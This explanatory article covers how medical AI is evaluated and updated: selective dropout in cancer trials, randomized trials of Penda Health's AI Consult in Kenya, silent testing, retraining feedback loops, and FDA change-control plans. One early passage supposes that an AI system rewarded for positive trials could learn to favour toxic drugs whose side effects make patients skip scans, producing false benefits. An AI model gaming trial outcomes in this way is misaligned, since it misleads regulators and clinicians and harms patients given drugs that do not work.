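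Some readers thought Tao was instead concerned that an AI might obtain a positive trial for a drug that doesn't work. In a second post, Prasad agrees that this is possible but says people can already do it without AI. They can falsify data, and no system checks every study report against what happened to the patients. They can give the comparison group an outdated treatment, or poor care after the cancer returns, so that even survival looks better with the new drug. They can also change the analysis plan after seeing the results.

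Selective dropout is a less obvious problem that can make a useless drug look effective. Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and researchers need scans to see growth. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a useless, toxic drug and another 1,000 receive a placebo. In each group, the cancer grows in 600 patients by the six-month scan. But the drug makes 200 of those 600 feel so ill that they skip the scan, and the usual analysis stops counting them after their last visit. Researchers then see growth in 400 of the remaining 800 patients on the drug, or 50%, compared with 60% on placebo. A larger trial would have the same bias and would make the false benefit look more certain.

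Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but selective dropout undoes that. Prasad says he cannot prove that this has produced a false result, but that several drugs have properties that could lead to one. An AI system rewarded for positive trials could learn to favour such drugs, especially if it also chose the endpoint. Using death as the endpoint reduces this risk, because researchers can learn of a death even if the patient has stopped attending.

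### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on AI in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinical officer's notes during the visit but leaves every decision to the officer. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer can choose to read, and red for a serious problem the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

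Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied what happened when Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. They came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. A panel of 108 physicians rated notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), with treatment failure as the main outcome. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm, including harm from a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomized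 trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes.

| | Penda's 2025 rollout | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,347 patients analysed, 103 clinicians |
| Diagnosis, judged from notes | 16% fewer errors with AI | 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis with AI |
| Treatment, judged from notes | 13% fewer errors with AI | 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate plan with AI |
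| Patients' outcomes | Not feeling better after 8 days: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

Neither difference in patients' outcomes was statistically significant. In the trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after the planned adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw and adjusted results can differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

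The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. They also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, a small share of the patients but enough to matter when the groups had only 102 and 94 failures.

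Better notes do not prove better care, because clinicians in the trial could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers were partly grading the AI's writing. The trial found no improvement on more specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost about $0.04.

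The effect may also have been small because clinicians often did not follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%.

Two weeks may also be too short to show what the tool does best. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. A specialist confirmed it. If she had sent the child home, the family might have reported nothing wrong 14 days later. But one case can't show how often the tool helps, or how often it distracts a clinician from something else.

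Treatment failure would be a weak training reward. Treatment fails in only about 2% of visits, so about 85% of groups of eight visits would contain no failures, and GRPO would get no training signal from those groups. GRPO also compares attempts at the same task, whereas the eight visits would involve different patients. For rarer events such as hospital admission and death, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. Enrolling that many would take about two and a half years at this trial's rate, and OpenAI released stronger models than GPT-4o in much less time.

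### Silent testing, staged release and incident reports

Because outcomes are slow feedback, developers try to find a medical tool's faults before it can affect many patients. In silent testing, the tool runs on real cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output, so bad advice can't put the patient at risk. Penda did this with its comparison group in 2025, recording the alerts that those clinicians would have received. Silent testing can show how often a tool raises alerts and whether doctors reviewing the cases agree with them, but not how clinicians would respond.

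Staged release tests that response on a limited scale. In February 2024, an early version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. Penda reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The next version ran automatically. Before its release, testers found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, and engineers fixed this. When half the clinicians began using it in January 2025, the extra traffic made the tool too slow to be useful, a problem nobody had seen in testing.

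Clinicians also ignored many alerts at first. Penda's managers began tracking the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. This measure is a proxy, and a clinician could improve it by typing whatever cleared the alert. But it was somewhat related to quality, since physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green one.

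Incident reports can reveal harms that developers did not think to test for. Any member of Penda's staff can file one, and Korom and colleagues found no report in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. But someone has to notice an injury and suspect its cause before filing a report, and with the Therac-25 that took months. Reading a sample of ordinary cases can uncover more problems. When experts in the later trial read those 1,000 outputs with red alerts, they rated 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so.

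Retraining a model on patient outcomes after its release creates a further problem, because using the model changes those outcomes. Suppose a model warns of sepsis, the doctor gives antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill. The record shows a warning and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. A model trained on such records would learn not to warn about the patients whom its warnings helped most. Developers can avoid this by hiding the warnings for a random group of patients and comparing outcomes, but only while experts are uncertain whether the warnings help. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical AI agents, describes systems that improve through experience in clinics as a goal that developers have not achieved.

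### Rules for updating medical AI

Evidence gathered before an update may not apply to the updated system. In the United States, the manufacturer of an approved medical device normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

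For example, a company with a model that detects bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on scans from more hospitals. Under the plan, the company could release a new version only if it finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a separate set of scans labelled by radiologists. That check takes minutes, so the company can update the model often. But it measures agreement with radiologists, and the plan would not require a new trial to show that patients do better. The plan would not cover a model that changed itself after every patient without such limits.

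Some AI tools need no plan, because US law does not treat certain software that advises clinicians as a medical device if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. Kenya's regulator likewise decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Penda designed the tool so that another model could easily replace GPT-4o, but the trial cannot show how patients would fare with the replacement.
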